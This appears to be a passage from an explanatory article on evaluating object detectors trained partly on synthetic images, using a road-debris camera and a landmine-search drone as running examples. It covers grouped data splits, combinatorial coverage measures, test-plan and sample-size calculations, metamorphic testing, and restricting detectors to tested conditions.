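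The widely varied part of the data covers only the conditions someone thought to include. Hofmeijer and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every variation a detector will meet, so fully closing the gap may be impossible. For example, the road operator might replace orange street lamps with white ones, or smoke from a grass fire might drift across the road. Neither would be in the weather records, and a developer might not think to simulate them.

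One response is alignment, which trains a network to produce similar features whatever the conditions. In a common version, a second network learns to predict from the features which set of images a picture came from, and the detector learns to produce features that make this prediction fail. The method doesn't need a list of future conditions, but it still learns from the differences between the image sets it has. It also works less well for detection than for classifying whole pictures. Most of a picture is background, so the network mainly learns to produce similar features for backgrounds, and a ladder that covers 0.3 per cent of the frame has little influence on what it learns.

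## Testing whether the gap has closed

A developer needs real images to test whether adding synthetic ones to the training set helped. The simplest test is to set aside a random share of the labelled real images before training and score the detector on them. But if all the real images come from a few flights or days, the score is a poor guide to how the detector will perform on the next flight or day.

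### Why a random split misleads

Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) tested their detector with a random split and with a flight they had kept out of training. Their paper, *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines*, is the butterfly-mine study that Lekhak and colleagues summarise. The targets were inert PFM-1 mines and the casings that scatter them.

| Training images | Test images | AP, PFM-1 | AP, casing | Mean AP |
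|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% from seven flights | the other 30% | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Six flights, autumn 2019 | one flight, autumn 2017 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 71.5 |

The withheld flight and some of the training flights crossed rubble, so the training images included that kind of ground, but the light, the plants and the arrangement of the mines may have differed. In the random split, by contrast, the training set contained other images from the same flights as the test images. Both results are mean AP, so 71.5 doesn't mean that the detector found 71.5 per cent of the mines, although later summaries call the results accuracy or a rate of successful detection.

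*How to Implement Drones and Machine Learning* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same team, used 25 stitched aerial pictures with more than three times as much training data. In the best random split, the F1 score was 0.95 for mines and 0.89 for casings. In the best split that withheld a whole session of flights, it was 0.86 for mines and 0.98 for casings. The mean is 0.92 in both splits, so it doesn't show the drop for mines.

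The random split could also put the same mine in both the training set and the test set, because the team cut each stitched picture into crops that overlapped by 10 per cent. About a fifth of the ground therefore appears in more than one crop.

*AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes newer work at the same university, in which the drop was larger. On a separate collection of images, one detector's recall fell from 93 to 24 per cent, and another's from 85 to 14. The first detector's precision rose from 57 to 74 per cent, so a team that looked only at precision would have thought the new images were easier. The detector also did better on 3D-printed replicas than on real inert mines, so testing on replicas alone would have overestimated its performance on real ones.

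### Splitting by site, date and condition

In a more reliable test, the developer groups related images by flight, day, site or condition and puts each group entirely into either training or testing.

| Withheld from training | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| random images | performance on the same days and sites |
| whole days or weeks | performance on new days at a familiar site |
| whole sites | performance at a new site |
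| a whole condition, such as fog | performance in a condition missing from training |

The road camera stays where it is, so its developers mainly need to withhold some dates from training and test on those. Withholding whole weeks is safer than withholding single days, because neighbouring days often share the same weather and roadworks. The mine-search drone will fly over new fields, so its developers need to test it on fields withheld from training.

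Insertion adds two more ways for information to leak between the training and test sets. If the developers insert different ladders into copies of one frame and then split the results at random, the same background appears in both sets, and the same cut-out ladder can too. They should divide the photographs and the cut-outs before inserting anything, and use real ladders for the final test.

Developers comparing detectors trained with and without synthetic night images need to test both on real daytime and nighttime images, because the gap between day and night performance also shrinks if the detector gets worse by day. They should choose the confidence cut-off and the best version of each detector on a separate validation set, because making these choices on the test set gradually fits the detector to it.

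### Counting combinations of conditions

A split by condition requires a record of the conditions in each image, and the same record shows which combinations are missing. The method comes from software testing, where most failures depend on only one or two parameters. A t-way combination specifies the values of t factors, so "night and fog" is a two-way combination. The combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

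CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where D_t is the set of t-way combinations that occur in D, U_t is the set of all possible ones, and the bars mean "number of".

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four factors that have two values each. The factors form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The example's test set contains 19 of these, or 79 per cent. Even a set of nearly 7,500 tests of spacecraft software for a NASA mission did not include every two-way combination.

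The count should leave out impossible or irrelevant combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system by removing states that could not lead to a conflict. The data contained 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations. Coverage fell from 3.36 to 2.62 per cent, so the irrelevant states had made the data look more complete than it was.

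Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for comparing two datasets, the set-difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCC_t(use, training) = |use_t \ training_t| / |use_t|.

The backslash means "without", so the top line counts combinations that occur in use but not in training. The result is 0 if training includes every combination found in use and 1 if it includes none of them.

### A test on pictures of aircraft

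In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), Cody, Adams and colleagues applied both measures to satellite images from California. They trained a network on about 22,000 images from the south of the state and tested it on about 10,000 from the north. The task was classification, which is simpler than detection. *Structured Relevance Determination and Channel Additive Gaussian Processes for Image Data* (2026) describes the images as 20 pixels square, and the network only had to decide whether each one had an aeroplane at its centre.

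The 12 factors, the mean and variance of six colour measurements, were each divided into three levels. Pairing every level with "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations present | 60 of 72 | 67 of 72 |
| Of these, missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The network trained on the south reached 93 per cent accuracy in the north, below the target of 98. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports no such drop for the network trained on the north and tested in the south. The set difference would predict this pattern, although a single pair of regions is weak evidence.

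Cody and colleagues then used the measure to choose extra training images. They looked for five-way combinations that occurred only in the north and moved the images containing them into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining northern images was 96 per cent with 146 such images, and 97 per cent with 157 images chosen by a slightly different rule. Choosing the same numbers of images at random gave 95 per cent.

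This comparison favours the targeted images, because moving unusual images into training also removes them from the test. If the network would have misclassified all 146, removing them from about 10,000 test images would by itself raise a score of 95 per cent to about 96.4. That could explain all of the first set's advantage and much of the second's. A fairer test would score every version on the same images.

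The colour statistics also give little direct information about hour or weather. A later experiment by Lanus and colleagues used recorded conditions from RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images. Leaving an hour of the day or a type of landscape out of training had a statistically significant effect on precision, recall and F1. Leaving out a season significantly affected only recall, and leaving out a range of viewing angles had no significant effect.

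### Coverage before and after insertion

Suppose the road camera's developers record three factors: day or night, clear or foggy, and ladder or no ladder. These give 12 two-way combinations, all of which will occur when the camera is in use. The original pool contains pictures of clear days with and without ladders, and of clear nights without ladders. The developers keep these pictures whenever they add new ones.

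| Training set | Combinations present | SDCC for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 7 of 12 | 0.42 |
| Ladders inserted into all backgrounds | 8 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Empty foggy daytime frames added | 10 of 12 | 0.17 |
| Ladders inserted into those frames | 11 of 12 | 0.08 |

Inserting objects into the original pool adds only one of the missing combinations, "ladder at night", because the other four all involve fog. A foggy night is the only combination still missing at the end.

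The measure counts a sunlit ladder pasted into a dark frame as a ladder at night, so it doesn't detect missing coupling between the object and the scene. It also counts one foggy frame the same as a thousand, so it doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore checks first whether the data adequately reflects the distribution of conditions, then whether any combinations are missing. Adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier count of combinations.

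### How many combinations to test

Four times of day, four kinds of weather, three levels of occlusion and three kinds of emplacement make 144 combinations. Testing every pair of conditions from different factors together at least once takes only 16, which is the minimum because time of day and weather alone form 16 pairs. The table shows one such plan for the mine-search drone, with occlusion first and emplacement second in each cell.

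| | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | none, flat | light, tilted | heavy, half buried | light, half buried |
| Noon | light, half buried | none, flat | heavy, flat | heavy, tilted |
| Dusk | heavy, tilted | none, half buried | none, tilted | light, flat |
| Night | light, tilted | heavy, flat | light, flat | none, half buried |

The plan pairs every level of occlusion with every hour, kind of weather and emplacement, and it pairs every emplacement with every hour and kind of weather. Running fewer tests makes failures harder to explain. If the detector does badly at dawn in rain, the cause may be the heavy occlusion or the burial used in that test, and the team needs further tests to find out. The plan also leaves out most three-way combinations.

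### How many objects to test

Each combination needs enough objects for a useful estimate of recall. The usual formula is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected recall, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For a recall of 0.80 and a margin of 5 points, n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 246 objects. All 144 combinations would need 35,424 objects, and the 16 in the plan would need 3,936.

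A team that can't collect that many objects can accept a margin of 10 points for each combination, which takes 62 objects per combination and 992 in total. Each hour and each kind of weather then has 248 objects across its four combinations, enough to estimate its average recall to within about 5 points.

The difference between two recalls is harder to measure precisely than either recall alone. With 246 objects by day and another 246 at night, each recall has a margin of error of 5 points, but the difference between them has one of about 7. A measured gap of 4 points is therefore consistent with no real gap or with one of 11 points.

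A severe failure can be detected with far fewer objects. The detector in Baur and colleagues' follow-up found only one of 26 half-buried mines, after training on very few examples of them. If the 26 mines count as independent, its recall for half-buried mines is almost certainly below 20 per cent, compared with the paper's headline figure of 91.8 per cent for visible mines.

The formula assumes that the result for each object is independent of the others. This is not true of frames from one video. A ladder in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames per second, but the ladder, the light and the background hardly change, so if the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

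Statisticians correct for such repetition with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per object, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same object, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 246 frames show only ten ladders and ρ is 0.9, they provide about as much information as 11 independent objects, and the margin of error is roughly 24 points instead of 5.

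The same problem occurs with sites. A field with 246 mines can give a precise estimate of recall for that field, but it doesn't show how much recall varies between fields. Baur and colleagues' withheld test has the same limit because it is a single flight.

### Synthetic tests that change one factor

Synthetic pictures can be made to differ in only one respect, which real ones rarely do. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic data a "probe", because it allows controlled experiments into the causes of failure. The road camera's developers could take one picture of a ladder and add computed fog with a visibility of 1,000, 500, 250 and 150 metres. If the detector first misses the ladder when visibility falls to 250 metres, the computed fog must be the cause. Repeating this with many ladders and backgrounds gives a curve of recall against visibility.

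The curve describes computed fog, so the developers need real foggy pictures to check it, as Pais and colleagues checked their darkened photographs against real darkness. Agreement at a few real densities would justify using the curve for the densities in between, but not for fog much thicker than any in the real pictures.

Inserted objects can also be used to test a detector. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) describes MetaOD, a program that adds one object to a photograph, away from the existing ones, and checks whether the detector still finds everything it found before. This needs no labels because the detector's output on the original picture serves as the reference. From 292,206 images, MetaOD found 38,345 errors in eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In one example, a detector no longer found a cyclist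 and several cars after MetaOD inserted another vehicle.

MetaOD ignores the detector's result for the inserted object because unnatural blending can affect that result. The test can therefore show that inserting a ladder makes the detector miss a car, but it can't measure how well the detector finds ladders.

A synthetic test becomes circular if it uses the same generator as the training images. Suppose the generator gives every ladder a slightly smooth edge and makes fog too thin. The detector can learn both faults and score higher on the test as a result. Malizia and colleagues' mine detectors had near-perfect synthetic scores, which illustrate how little such a test can reveal. Using a different renderer and different 3D models for the test removes some shared faults, but two programs can still use the same simplified model of fog. Developers can check for this by scoring several detectors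 on both synthetic and real pictures. If the two tests rank the detectors differently, developers shouldn't use the synthetic test to choose which one goes into service.

### Monitoring and restricted use

No test set will include every condition. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, recommends measuring how well the data covers the area of application. One way is to divide that area into a grid and check that every cell contains data. If developers can't show by measurement that coverage is adequate, as in open-ended environments, it calls for a strategy for handling new situations in operation, such as logging them.

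For the road camera, a program could record the hour, rainfall, visibility and brightness with each frame and flag combinations missing from the tests. People could then label some of these frames for training and keep others for the next test. This method can catch only conditions that someone thought to record. Cody and colleagues also compared images by the features a network extracts from them, which requires no labels or list of conditions. The northern aeroplanes that their network misclassified tended to differ more in these features from the southern images than those it recognised. A similar measure could flag an unfamiliar scene, such as smoke across the road, while the camera is in use.

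Missed objects are harder to monitor because they leave no entry in the detector's log. The road operator can compare the log with reports of debris from patrols and drivers. A mine-clearance team can check whether the detector reported the mines the team later finds on the ground, but it also has to search some areas the detector reported as empty, because otherwise it won't find the mines the detector missed there.

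The developers can also restrict the detector to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. Aviation has long done this with the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which an aircraft may fly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the flight envelope to illustrate how to specify the range of conditions in which a machine learning system is allowed to operate. For a detector, the limits should apply to combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, as well as to single conditions.

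A mine-search team can usually wait for better light or shorter grass, so restricting the drone to tested conditions mainly delays the search. The road camera has to run in all conditions, and drivers may need its warnings most in fog. It needs a visibility sensor that doesn't depend on the detector, and a fallback such as an alert to a human operator or a lower speed limit. When the drone does photograph ground outside the tested conditions, the map should mark that ground as unsearched, so that nobody takes a lack of detections to mean it is clear.
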